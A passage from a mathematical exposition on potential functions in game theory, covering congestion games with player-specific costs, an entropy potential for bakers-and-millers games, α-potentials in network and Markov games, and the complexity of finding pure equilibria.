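A player who has moved never wants to move again. When they chose their facility, it held the extra user and every other facility had its old number of users. After that, their own facility is never more crowded than it was then, and the others are never less crowded than they were. Each player therefore moves at most once, and the chain ends. At that point, players who never moved don't want to move either. If one at the facility with the extra user did, the chain would continue, and for those elsewhere, no other facility has become less crowded since the old equilibrium.

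The proof compares each player's costs only with that player's other costs, so it works for any personal prices. In the proof, the number of players who have not yet moved falls with each move, but this number is not a potential because it depends on the history of the chain and not on the outcome alone.

A game can therefore have a pure equilibrium without a potential. Apt's variant of matching pennies is one specially built example. The class here is broad and natural, and every game in it has a pure equilibrium, though some have no potential.

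### Reaching an equilibrium from any starting point

Adding players one at a time proves that an equilibrium exists, but in the game all players are present from the start. Milchtaich also showed that from any outcome, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium.

The idea is to hold all players in place and release them one at a time. A newly released player moves to the facility with the lowest cost for them, which can set off a chain like the one above among the players released earlier. When that chain ends, the facility that the new player left may have one user fewer than before. A released player may then move there, which opens another vacancy, and so on. A player who fills a vacancy never goes back to the facility they left, because returning would cost at least as much as staying there would have. This second chain therefore also ends, and then no released player wants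 to move.

With n players and r facilities, the whole sequence needs at most r · n(n + 1)/2 moves, which is 18 for three players and three facilities. In the example, one move is enough. At each outcome in the cycle, two players want to move. One of them continues the cycle, and the other goes straight to an equilibrium. At the start, for instance, player 2 pays 7 and could reach an equilibrium by moving to facility 3, where they would be alone and pay 3.

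If a coin toss decides which of the two players moves next, the chance that they are still circling after ten moves is 1 in 1,024. In general, Milchtaich shows that the players reach an equilibrium with probability 1 if every discontented player always has at least some fixed chance of moving next.

### Two facilities, two players and unequal sizes

With only two facilities, improving moves always end. Suppose they formed a cycle, and consider the moment when facility 2 has the most users. The player who has just joined facility 2 preferred it even though facility 1 was at its emptiest. At every other moment in the cycle, facility 2 is no fuller and facility 1 no emptier, so this player never moves back, and the cycle cannot close. By Monderer and Shapley's theorem, the game therefore has a generalized ordinal potential, although it usually has no exact potential.

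With two players and any number of facilities, a sequence of best replies always ends, but a sequence of other improving moves may go on forever. Suppose each player has a different favourite facility, which costs them 1 alone and 4 shared. Whether shared or not, the other player's favourite costs them 2 and a third facility costs them 3. Player 1 starts at the third facility and player 2 at their own favourite. Player 1 moves to player 2's favourite, lowering their cost from 3 to 2. Player 2 now has a cost of 4 and moves to the third facility, which costs 3. Player 1 then moves to their own favourite, which costs 1. This is the starting position with the roles swapped, so three more such moves return the players to where they began.

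1. Player 1 joins player 2 and saves 1.
2. Player 2 leaves for the third facility and saves 1.
3. Player 1 moves to their own favourite and saves 1.
4. Player 2 joins player 1 there and saves 1.
5. Player 1 leaves for the third facility and saves 1.
6. Player 2 returns to their own favourite and saves 1.

If player 1 had gone straight to their own favourite, the game would have been over after one move.

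Both results also hold when players differ in size and prices depend on the load. With three players and three facilities, however, a game with players of different sizes may have no equilibrium. In Milchtaich's example, the players have sizes 1, 2 and 3. The table uses reciprocals of the payoffs, so a higher payoff becomes a lower cost.

| | Size | Cost at facility 3 | Only alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
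| **Player 1** | 1 | the load | facility 2: 3.16 alone, 3.67 with player 2 |
| **Player 2** | 2 | the load | facility 2: 2.86 alone, 5.45 with player 1 |
| **Player 3** | 3 | the load | facility 1: 4.5 |

Player 1 wants to use facility 3 exactly when player 3 does not, because player 1 would face a load of at least 4 if player 3 uses it and at most 3 otherwise. Similarly, player 2 wants to use facility 3 exactly when player 1 does not, and player 3 exactly when player 2 does not. If player 1 uses it, player 2 stays away, so player 3 uses it, and player 1 should stay away. If player 1 stays away, the same reasoning implies that player 1 should use it.

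The existence proof breaks down when players also differ in size, because a large newcomer may push out a small user, and the facility then doesn't return to its old load. An equilibrium can fail to exist here only when players differ in both size and how they value facilities, since players who differ only in size always have one if each uses a single facility and prices never fall with load.

When players differ in size, even fixed personal surcharges can leave a game without an equilibrium. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, constructs such a game with eight players and five facilities, although all prices come from one rising function and the players' personal costs are only surcharges. If prices are linear in the load, the game has a weighted potential whatever the players' sizes and surcharges.

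### Special cases with a potential

When players have equal size, a game can have a potential even if some players are more sensitive to crowding than others. Suppose player i's cost for using a facility with k users is a · p(k), where p is positive and common to all players, and a is a positive factor that depends on the player and the facility. The logarithm of this cost is log a + log p(k), so the personal factor becomes an added term that doesn't depend on k. The game with logarithmic costs therefore has an exact potential. Taking logarithms doesn't change which moves are improving, so the same function is an ordinal potential for the original game.

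Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006), in *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions*, found this potential as a product for the case where each player's cost is their factor for the facility times its number of users. The product contains each player's factor for their chosen facility, and k! = 1 · 2 · … · k for each facility with k users. Each improving move shrinks the product by the same ratio as the mover's cost.

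For example, suppose player 1 has factor 1 at A, player 2 has factor 2 at A, and both have factor 3 at B. If both use A, their costs are 2 and 4, and the product is 1 · 2 · 2! = 4. If player 2 moves to B, player 2's cost falls from 4 to 3, and the product falls to 1 · 3 = 3.

Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues (2007) prove in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Constants* that a generalized ordinal potential exists whenever each user's personal constant for a facility combines with the common price through an operation such as addition or multiplication.

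Milchtaich's six-move cycle falls outside this class. A player's price there is 5 + m · (4 − 6/k), where k is the number of users and the personal factor m is 1 or 2. Because m multiplies only part of the price, neither adding a surcharge nor scaling the whole price can turn one player's price into another's. Gairing and colleagues show that linear prices with a personal slope and a constant can also produce an endless sequence of best replies in a three-player game. They also show that some three-player games have no equilibrium if a strategy may contain two facilities, even when the prices have no constant.

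### Bakers, millers and the entropy potential

A player may also care about who the other users are. In the bakers and millers game, each baker and miller chooses a location. Bakers want many millers to buy flour from and few competing bakers, while millers want many bakers to sell to and few competing millers. A baker's payoff is the number of millers at the location divided by the number of bakers, and a miller's payoff is the inverse ratio. Equivalently, each player's cost can be taken to be their own type's share of the users at their location.

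*The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2025) studies the version in which each baker can reach only some locations. If the millers stay put, the bakers play an ordinary congestion game. They split each location's millers as players split a fixed building cost, and the harmonic sum gives a potential. The same holds for the millers if the bakers stay put, but each of these functions is a potential only for one side's moves.

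Krogmann and colleagues used an algorithm to prove that an equilibrium exists. The algorithm places the bakers, adds the millers one at a time, and then rearranges the bakers. It relies on the millers being free to go anywhere. Krogmann and colleagues left open whether the result could also be proved with a potential function.

Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, found one. Kesselheim's arrival argument shows why it works. Let each player pay the logarithm of their own type's share on arrival, so the k-th user of a location who is the j-th of their type pays log j − log k. At a location with five bakers and seven millers, these payments add up to

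log(5! · 7! / 12!),

whatever the order of arrival. When a player deviates, the sum therefore changes by exactly the change in the logarithm of that player's own-type share. It is an exact potential for the game with logarithmic costs and an ordinal potential for the original game.

Removing the logarithm from this expression and inverting the result gives 12!/(5! · 7!) = 792, the number of possible patterns of bakers and millers when the users stand in a line. The potential is named after Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly mixed a group is. For large groups, the logarithm of the number of patterns is roughly the number of users times the Shannon entropy of the mix.

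Alimi and colleagues illustrate the game with eight bakers and ten millers at two locations, v and w. From the starting outcome, either a baker at w or a miller at v can improve by moving. The fourth column gives the product of the numbers of patterns at the two locations.

| | Bakers and millers at v | Bakers and millers at w | Patterns | Mover's own-type share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 and 7 | 3 and 3 | 792 · 20 = 15,840 | – |
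| A baker moves to v | 6 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 1,716 · 10 = 17,160 | from 1/2 to 6/13 |
| A miller moves to w | 5 and 6 | 3 and 4 | 462 · 35 = 16,170 | from 7/12 to 4/7 |

The baker's share falls by a factor of 13/12 and the miller's by 49/48, and the number of patterns grows by the same factors. The potential is minus the logarithm of that number, so it falls with each move.

The argument does not depend on which locations a player can reach or on the number of types, so it covers the version in which the millers are restricted too, which Krogmann and colleagues had also left open. It also bounds the number of improving moves by order n³ · log q for n players of q types. For 18 players of two types, the bound is about 4,050 moves, while such a game with two locations has 262,144 outcomes.

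Reversing the sign of the same function settles a question about players who want to be among their own kind. In *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents*, Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues (2023) consider red and blue players, such as fans choosing a pub, who are satisfied once their own colour makes up at least a share τ of the users. Below τ, they prefer a higher share.

Total cost, the sum of the other colour's shares, fails as a potential even for τ = 1. Suppose a red player leaves a pub with 18 red fans among 100 for one with a single red fan among 10. The mover's own-colour share rises from 0.18 to 2/11, or about 0.182, but total cost rises from 31.32 to 31.43. (The published example has 19 red fans among 100, but then the move would lower the mover's share.)

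Gadea Harder and colleagues therefore counted the players in the minority at their facility. An improving move never raises this number but can leave it the same, for example when a red player moves between two facilities with red majorities, so the count alone does not rule out cycles. By adding a sorted list of the players' payoffs, they proved that improving moves end if τ is at most 1/2, and they conjectured the same for every τ.

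The entropy potential proves the conjecture. An improving move always raises the mover's own-colour share, whatever τ is, so the logarithm of the number of patterns falls. In the pub example, the logarithm falls by log(100/99). The result also extends to more than two colours. Alimi and colleagues report using ChatGPT to explore candidate functions, including in the work that led to this potential.

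Both games therefore had a potential that no one had found. If the bakers differ in size, however, Krogmann and colleagues showed that improving moves can form a cycle, even when every player may choose any location. The cycle rules out a potential for that version.

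## Unequal influence and games played over time: a potential with a bounded error

A potential function that tracks players' costs only up to a multiplicative factor works badly when costs can be zero or negative, as in matching pennies, where the winner's cost is −1. An α-potential instead changes by an amount within α of the change in a player's cost when that player switches strategy.

### The smallest possible error between two players

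Suppose two neighbours can each play music or keep quiet. If both play, the clash lowers the first neighbour's payoff by a and the second's by b. Otherwise neither payoff is reduced. The table shows the four-cycle test, starting with both neighbours quiet. The last column is for the best possible candidate potential function when a = 1 and b = 5.

| Move | Change in the mover's cost | With a = 1, b = 5 | Change in the function |
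|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour starts | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second neighbour starts | +b | +5 | +4 |
| First neighbour stops | −a | −1 | −2 |
| Second neighbour stops | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | b − a | 4 | 0 |

The cost changes around the cycle sum to b − a, while the changes in any function sum to zero. An exact potential therefore exists only if the clash hurts both neighbours equally. For any function, the four differences between the cost changes and the function's changes sum to b − a, so at least one of these errors is at least |b − a|/4 in size.

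Spreading the error equally over the moves attains this minimum. The resulting function is 0 if both players are quiet, −(b − a)/4 if only the first plays, (b − a)/4 if only the second plays, and (a + b)/2 if both play. In the example these values are 0, −1, 1 and 3, and the error is 1 on every move.

A simpler candidate is (a + b)/2 if both play and 0 otherwise. It makes no error when one neighbour starts or stops while the other is quiet, but it errs by |b − a|/2, twice the minimum, when the other is playing. However, it extends to any number of players, because we can add up this function over all pairs.

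### From a bounded error to a bounded saving

Let s be an outcome with the lowest value of an α-potential Φ, and let s′ be the outcome after player i deviates from s. Then Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is at least 0. The change in player i's cost is at most α below the change in Φ, so

cᵢ(s′) − cᵢ(s) ≥ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − α ≥ −α.

Therefore, no player can save more than α by leaving s. If Φ(s) is only within ε of the lowest value, no player can save more than α + ε. As with an exact potential, s only needs to be a local minimum for the α bound to hold.

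Suppose each neighbour values playing music at 4. This value depends only on the neighbour's own choice, so subtracting 4 from the function for each neighbour who plays leaves its errors unchanged.

| Outcome | First neighbour's cost | Second neighbour's cost | Function (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first plays | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| Only the second plays | 0 | −4 | −3 |
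| Both play | −3 | 1 | −5 |

Two outcomes minimise the potential. If only the first neighbour plays, neither can gain by switching. If both play, the second neighbour pays 1 but would pay 0 by stopping. That saving is exactly α, so the guarantee can't be tightened in general.

In matching pennies the four cost changes sum to −8, so every function is off by at least 2 on some move. A constant function is off by 2 on every move, so the smallest α is 2. But costs in this game are either 1 or −1, so no player can ever save more than 2, and every outcome satisfies the guarantee.

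A constant function is an α-potential for any finite game if α is the largest change in cost that a deviation can cause. Every finite game therefore has an α-potential for some α, and its usefulness depends on how α compares with the amounts that players can save.

### A common part and a cycling part

The music game is partly a game with an exact potential and partly a game of matching pennies. Candogan and colleagues showed that every finite game splits up in this way. They draw each outcome as a point, connect two outcomes if a single player can move between them, and label each connection with the mover's change in cost. This picture leaves out any part of a player's cost that depends only on the others' choices, because no deviation changes it. That is the nonstrategic part of the game. The labels then split in exactly one way into two further parts:

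- In the potential part, every label is the change in one common function.
- In the harmonic part, the labels on all the moves that players could make from any given outcome add up to zero.

The split comes from the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem that physicists use to separate the part of a field that runs downhill from the part that circulates. For a general network, the theorem also yields a third part, circulation around triangles. This part vanishes in games because any three outcomes that are each one deviation from the other two differ in only one player's strategy, and that player's cost changes around the triangle sum to zero.

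In the music game, the potential part is the function in the first table, and the harmonic part raises the mover's cost by 1 on each of the four moves. If the neighbours go round in the opposite direction, each move in the harmonic part lowers the mover's cost by 1, so the harmonic part is matching pennies at half the stakes.

Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium because, by definition, the possible cost changes at each outcome add up to zero. So either some player can lower their cost by deviating, or no deviation by anyone changes the deviator's cost. A mixed equilibrium is easy to find, however, because Candogan and colleagues proved that it is always an equilibrium for all players to choose uniformly at random among their strategies.

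Their example with three drivers and two roads contains both parts. Driver 1 loses 2 for every other driver on the same road. Drivers 2 and 3 do not care about driver 1, but driver 2 loses 1 by sharing a road with driver 3, who gains 1 from it. The game has no pure equilibrium, since driver 2 always wants to get away from driver 3, who wants to follow.

| If these two share a road | Potential part | Harmonic part |
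|---|---|---|
| Drivers 1 and 2 | each pays 1 | driver 1 pays 1, driver 2 gains 1 |
| Drivers 1 and 3 | each pays 1 | driver 1 pays 1, driver 3 gains 1 |
| Drivers 2 and 3 | nothing | driver 2 pays 1, driver 3 gains 1 |

The common function is the number of drivers who share a road with driver 1. Its error is at most 2, and it is lowest when driver 1 is alone on a road. Then only driver 2 wants to move, and would save 1 by doing so.

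Removing the harmonic part of a game leaves the exact potential game closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared errors over all moves. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this decomposition to measure how close a game is to having a potential. The measure is 0 if and only if the game is harmonic.

### Where improving moves settle in near-potential games

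The largest error matters more for the guarantee on savings than the sum of squared errors. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) defines the distance between two games as the largest difference between a mover's cost change in one game and in the other for the same move. A game has an α-potential if and only if it is within distance α of a game with an exact potential.

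The four-cycle conditions are linear equations in the costs, so finding the closest such game is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The corresponding problems for weighted and ordinal potentials are not convex. In one of their examples with two players and two strategies each, the four cost changes sum to −8, and the closest potential game is at distance 2, a quarter of the sum's absolute value. Improving moves in this game still always end at its only equilibrium, so a large α does not imply that improving moves can cycle.

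If play does cycle, the distance limits how much any player could gain by switching. Suppose that at each step a randomly chosen player makes an improving move, if that player has one. Eventually, play visits only outcomes to which it can always return. If there is just one, it is a pure equilibrium. Otherwise, any improving move from one of these outcomes can be followed by further improving moves that lead back to that outcome. The shortest such cycle visits no outcome twice, so it has at most h moves, where h is the number of outcomes in the game.

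In the nearby potential game, the movers' cost changes around this cycle sum to zero. Each cost change in the actual game differs from the corresponding one in the potential game by at most α, so the savings around the cycle add up to at most h · α. Every move in the cycle saves something, so no single move saves more than h · α. So after some time, play stays among outcomes from which nobody can save more than h · α.

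This bound is weak for all but small games. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 outcomes, so even with α = 0.01, the theorem only limits savings to 10.24. The bound improves if players move only when they save more than α. Each move then lowers the α-potential, because its change differs from the change in the mover's cost by at most α. In a finite game such moves must end, at an outcome where nobody can save more than α, however many outcomes the game has.

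The theorem needs a nearby potential game. Being close to a game whose improving moves end is not enough, as another example of Candogan and colleagues shows. Its costs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −1, 0 | −0.01, −2 |

Improving moves end with both players at B. Raising player 1's cost there by 0.02, from −0.01 to 0.01, makes the moves cycle through all four outcomes forever, because player 1 then prefers to leave and player 2 returns to A as well. At one of these outcomes, player 2 can save 2 by moving. The original game was not near a potential game, however. Its four cost changes sum to −3.99, so its α is about 1 and h · α is about 4.

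### Networks with one-sided influence

The average that we used for the two neighbours also works in networks. Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, study players who each choose a number, such as an effort or the strength of an opinion. If player i chooses aᵢ, the cost is

cᵢ = aᵢ²/2 − βᵢ · aᵢ − γ · aᵢ · Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ · aⱼ,

where βᵢ is player i's own inclination, Gᵢⱼ is the influence of player j on player i, and γ is the overall strength of influence. If influence is mutual, meaning that Gᵢⱼ = Gⱼᵢ for every pair, the game has an exact potential that includes each pair's interaction once. If not, we can put the average of Gᵢⱼ and Gⱼᵢ in its place.

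When player i changes aᵢ by some amount, the error of this function is half of γ times that amount, times the sum of (Gᵢⱼ − Gⱼᵢ) · aⱼ over the other players. It is therefore an α-potential with

α = ½ · |γ| · A · D · maxᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ − Gⱼᵢ|,

where A is the largest number anyone can choose, ignoring signs, and D is the largest change anyone can make. If the choices range from −1 to 1 and γ is 1, α is simply the largest total asymmetry of any one player's links.

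The bound depends on how unequal influence is, not on how strong it is. Suppose 100 friends all influence each other with weights within 0.0001 of 1. The weights between any two friends then differ by at most 0.0002, so α is at most about 0.02, even though the others' combined influence on each friend is about 99. One friend could be ten times as influential as the rest without raising α, as long as the others influenced that friend just as strongly in return.

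Rokade and colleagues also list random networks in which α vanishes as the number of players N grows, but these cases are less informative than they look. In one, each possible one-way link appears with probability below 1/N², so the expected number of links in the whole network tends to zero, and α is small because most likely no player influences another. If each link appeared with probability ½ instead, a player would have (N − 1)/2 one-sided links on average, and α would grow in proportion to N.

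In their simulations, 100 players had influences close to 1 or −1 on each other, and α averaged 0.00008 over 100 such networks. Play settled in every network when players changed their choice only for savings above 2α. When players changed their choice for any saving, play had not settled after 10,000 steps in 11 of the 100 networks.

For other smooth costs, we can build the function along a path, as for an exact potential. All players start at some fixed outcome and move together in a straight line to the target outcome. In each tiny step, each player's own move changes that player's cost a little, and the function is the sum of these changes. An exact potential requires certain mixed second derivatives to be equal. For each player, we total the differences between these derivatives over all pairs of players that include that player. The error is at most D²/2 times the largest such total.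 If the neighbours in the first example choose volumes between 0 and 1 and have costs of a and b times the product of the volumes, the path from silence gives (a + b)/2 times the product, and the bound gives α = |b − a|/2.

### Games with a state that changes over time

A Markov game models decisions that affect later ones. It has a set of states, such as the positions of cars on a road. At each step the players see the current state and choose actions, and each incurs a cost that depends on the state and the actions. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and may also depend on the actions. A player's strategy is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the player's overall cost is the expected sum of these costs over time. Later costs usually count for less, by a fixed discount factor per step.

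*Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) defines a Markov potential game as one that has a particular function of the starting state and all players' policies. Whenever one player switches policy, this function must change by exactly as much as that player's long-run cost, from every starting state. *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023) states the equivalent of Sandholm's split: each player's long-run cost must be the sum of a term common to all players and a term that depends only on the others' policies.

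A game played over time can lack a potential even if the players' immediate costs have an exact potential in every state. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails and pay nothing. The next state is "same" if their choices match and "different" if they don't. In "same", player 2 pays player 1 a fixed sum, and in "different", player 1 pays player 2 that sum, whatever they do there. Current actions never affect current costs, so a constant is an exact potential in each state. But the game as a whole is matching pennies, which has no potential of any kind.

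*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives a less contrived example, a prisoner's dilemma played over several stages. Each stage has an exact potential, but the two players can take turns changing their policies, each gaining from their own changes, and return to their original policies after four changes.

The cause in both examples is that actions influence the next state, and players may value that state differently. If actions don't influence it, a potential in every state is enough to give the whole game a potential. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among several sufficient conditions. The probability of each state at each step is then the same whatever the players do. When one player changes policy, that player's expected cost at each step therefore changes by as much as the expected potential of the state. The discounted sum of these expected potentials over all steps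 is a potential for the whole game.

Conversely, a Markov game can have a potential even though one of its states does not. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) constructs a game in which two players first face a state without a potential. In the next state, each receives what the other received in the first, scaled up to offset one step of discounting. Each player's discounted total over the two steps is therefore the sum of both players' payoffs in the first state, and this sum serves as the potential for that part of the game.

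Exact potentials remain rare in dynamic games. Hao and Shi point out that players' actions often affect a shared state while their costs differ, so one function can seldom match the change in cost from every player's deviation. *Markov α-Potential Games* therefore allows an error of up to α in the definition. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an α-potential for some α, but *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) notes that this α can be arbitrarily large, just as a constant function can be a useless α-potential in a game without states.

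For such games, *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2025) describes finding α as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, since the error must stay within α for every possible pair of policies. An explicit formula is easier to obtain when the players affect each other's costs but not each other's movements.

### Vehicles that react to each other unequally

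Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study such a game in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*. Each vehicle steers according to its own state only, and is penalized for its effort, for missing its target and for being near others. At any moment, vehicle i's penalty for being near vehicle j is λᵢⱼ · K, where K depends only on their relative position and is the same for both vehicles. The weight λᵢⱼ can differ from λⱼᵢ, since a motorcyclist has more reason to avoid a lorry than the other way round.

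Their α-potential adds up all the vehicles' own costs and, for each pair, the average weight (λᵢⱼ + λⱼᵢ)/2 times K, over the whole journey. If one vehicle changes its policy, no other vehicle's path changes. The own costs therefore match exactly, and the error comes only from the difference between the true weight and the average. If the journey lasts for time T and K never exceeds K_max in size, this gives

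α ≤ T · K_max · maxᵢ Σⱼ |λᵢⱼ − λⱼᵢ|.

If K is never negative, its total over the journey lies between 0 and T · K_max, and half of this bound is enough.

Rescaling the players' costs can reduce the error, as with a weighted potential. If a lorry has weight 1 and a motorcycle has weight 5, multiplying the lorry's costs by 5 makes the weights equal, and the lowest point of the new function is an exact equilibrium. For more than two vehicles, Hu and colleagues prove that suitable scaling factors exist if and only if two conditions hold. Whenever one vehicle reacts to another, the other also reacts to it, and the product of the weights around every closed loop of vehicles is the same in both directions.

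The second condition holds, for example, if each weight is the sensitivity of the vehicle that reacts times the size of the vehicle it reacts to. It fails for three vehicles on a roundabout if each gives weight 2 to the vehicle ahead and weight 1 to the vehicle behind, because the product of the weights around the roundabout is 8 in one direction and 1 in the other. For each vehicle, the absolute differences between the weights it gives the other two and the weights they give it sum to 2, and no rescaling lowers the largest of these sums. In general, a sequence of linear programmes finds the best scaling factors, and each programme halves the range that could contain the smallest achievable value of the largest sum.

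If all weights are mutual and no cost is negative, policies that minimise the function also have a total cost of at most twice the optimum, for the same reason as with the penalties for separated friends. If scaling factors make the weights match, the limit is twice the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. This is 10 for the lorry and the motorcycle, so an exact equilibrium can have a weaker guarantee on total cost.

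### A crowd in which the error shrinks

In *Distributed Games with Jumps*, Guo, Li and Zhang (2025) compute how α changes as players are added. In their game, N pedestrians each walk towards a destination, subject to random shocks. Each tries to minimise the sum of effort, a penalty for missing the destination, and the average of qᵢⱼ · K over the N − 1 others. K again depends on relative position, and can lead pedestrians to avoid crowds or stay together.

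The α-potential is built by the straight-line walk, with whole plans of movement in place of single numbers. Everybody's controls start at zero and grow in proportion to their final size, and the function adds up each player's own marginal cost along the way. A pedestrian's position is where the shocks alone would have put them plus the displacement caused by their own controls, so when the controls are at a fraction r of full size, the displacement is too. The function therefore only needs each pedestrian's position and displacement. Finding an approximate equilibrium becomes a standard control problem with one objective, instead of N problems that depend on each other.

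The error is at most

α ≤ T · B² · U² · κ · maxᵢ Σⱼ |qᵢⱼ − qⱼᵢ| / (N − 1).

T is the duration, B measures how strongly controls move a pedestrian, U limits each pedestrian's total control, and κ limits how sharply K curves. The last part is the average asymmetry between one pedestrian and the others. It is zero if all weights are mutual, and it shrinks in proportion as the two weights in each pair get closer.

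Adding people does not by itself reduce the error bound. If the two weights differ by 0.1 in every pair, the bound stays at 0.1 · T · B² · U² · κ regardless of the crowd's size. It shrinks if most pairs are nearly symmetric, for instance because unequal influence occurs mainly between people close to each other in a social network.

Suppose each person has at most three direct contacts, and the two weights differ by at most 0.2 between contacts, 0.04 between contacts of contacts, and so on. At most 3 people are one link away, 9 are two links away and 27 are three links away. The total asymmetry for one person is at most 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, which is 1.5 even in an infinite crowd. Dividing by N − 1 gives 0.1 for 16 people and 0.01 for 151. Each person's cost depends on the average interaction, so it doesn't shrink in the same way.

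The rate depends on how quickly asymmetry fades compared with how quickly the number of people grows. With three contacts each, Guo and colleagues' formulas give these rates:

| Largest difference in weights at a distance of ℓ links | The bound on α falls like |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to the power ℓ | 1/N |
| 1/3 to the power ℓ | ln N / N |
| 0.5 to the power ℓ | 1/N^0.63 |
| 1/ℓ | ln ln N / ln N |

In the last case, adding people hardly helps, because ln ln N / ln N falls only from 0.33 for 100 people to 0.19 for a million.

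Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, study what happens as the number of players N tends to infinity. In the limit, each player responds only to the distribution of all the others, as in the continuum of drivers at charging stations. The α-potentials, divided by N, converge to a single objective for the whole population. The error tends to zero if and only if the limiting game satisfies the standard conditions for a potential, and players who minimise the finite functions then approach an equilibrium of the limiting game. In one of their examples, the limiting game has an exact potential although none of the finite games does.

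## How many moves it takes and which equilibrium is reached

An exact potential guarantees that improving moves end, but not that they end soon. In the game below, three players each choose 0 or 1 and all have the same cost function, which is therefore an exact potential.

| Choices of players 1, 2 and 3 | Cost to each player |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
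| 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Any other | 5 |

From the first row, only one player can gain by switching at each step, so play goes down the table row by row. It takes four moves, although only two players end up with a different choice, because player 3 switches to 1 and later back. The longest forced path of this kind has 13 moves for five players and 50 for seven, and its length grows exponentially with the number of players.

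The table of costs also grows exponentially, and a computer can find its lowest entry by reading it once. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, point out that the speed of finding an equilibrium is therefore a meaningful question only for games with a short description. Congestion games have a short description, which lists the facilities, prices and strategies. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of this description.

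### When every player uses one facility

Improving moves always end quickly if each player uses a single facility. With n players and m facilities, the game has at most n · m different prices, and we can replace each with its rank, counting the lowest as 1. A player considering a move compares only two prices, so the same moves remain improving. Rosenthal's potential for the ranks is a sum of n whole numbers, none above n · m, and each improving move lowers it by at least 1. The players therefore make fewer than n²m moves. Twenty players with ten facilities need fewer than 4,000, although the game has 10²⁰ outcomes.

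The argument fails when players add up several prices, because ranks do not preserve the order of sums. Prices of 1 and 10 add up to more than prices of 4 and 5, but their ranks (1 and 4, against 2 and 3) have the same sum.

### Finding an equilibrium is as hard as any local search

In 1988, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search). A problem belongs to PLS if a fast algorithm can produce a starting solution, compute the value of any solution, and either find a better neighbouring solution or show that none exists. The task is to find a solution that has no better neighbour. Each step is fast, but the definition does not limit the number of steps.

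Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game fits this definition. The solutions are the outcomes, their value is Rosenthal's potential, and two outcomes are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that this problem is PLS-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS, and nobody knows of one.

The proof starts from a PLS-complete problem about true-or-false variables. Each clause has a weight and contains up to three variables, and it is violated if they all have the same value. The task is to assign values so that changing any single variable does not lower the total weight of the violated clauses.

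In the corresponding game, each variable is a player who chooses true or false, and each clause has two facilities, one for each value. In every clause that contains their variable, players use the facility for the value they chose. A facility costs nothing unless all the players in its clause use it, in which case its cost is the clause's weight.

Only the last of these users adds to Rosenthal's potential, so the potential equals the total weight of the violated clauses. If a player's switch satisfies a clause of weight 5 and violates one of weight 3, the player's cost and the potential both fall by 2. The pure equilibria of the game are therefore the solutions of the original problem.

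The result also holds if all players can choose from the same strategies. To prove this, Fabrikant and colleagues add a new facility for each player to all of that player's original strategies. This facility is free for a single user and extremely expensive for two, so in equilibrium exactly one player uses a strategy from each original list. A much longer proof covers networks in which players have different origins and destinations. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking later extended the hardness result to linear prices.

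### Games that need exponentially many moves

PLS-completeness leaves open the possibility that a fast algorithm exists. A related result of Fabrikant and colleagues holds whether or not one does. In some congestion games with short descriptions, every sequence of improving moves from a certain starting outcome to an equilibrium is exponentially long, whatever order the players move in.

Such games need prices of very different sizes. If all prices are whole numbers, each improving move lowers the potential by at least 1. With 100 players who each use at most ten facilities, and prices between 0 and 50, the potential is at most 50,000, so the players make at most 50,000 improving moves. But a price of 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits to write down, so a game with a short description can have a potential large enough to allow an enormous number of moves.

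Predicting where the moves lead is also hard. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium that players can reach from a given outcome is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than PLS.

### One common origin and destination

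A fast algorithm does exist if all players travel through a network from the same origin to the same destination and the delay on each link never falls as more players use it. In an example from Fabrikant and colleagues, three players travel from S to T.

| Link | Price for one user | Price for two | Price for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
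| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose player A goes via X and Y, player B via X, and player C via Y. They pay 9, 5 and 9, and the potential is 18. Player C can switch to the route via X and pay 8, which lowers the potential to 17. Player A now pays 7 and can switch to the route via Y and pay 5, which lowers the potential to 15. After that, no player can gain by switching alone.

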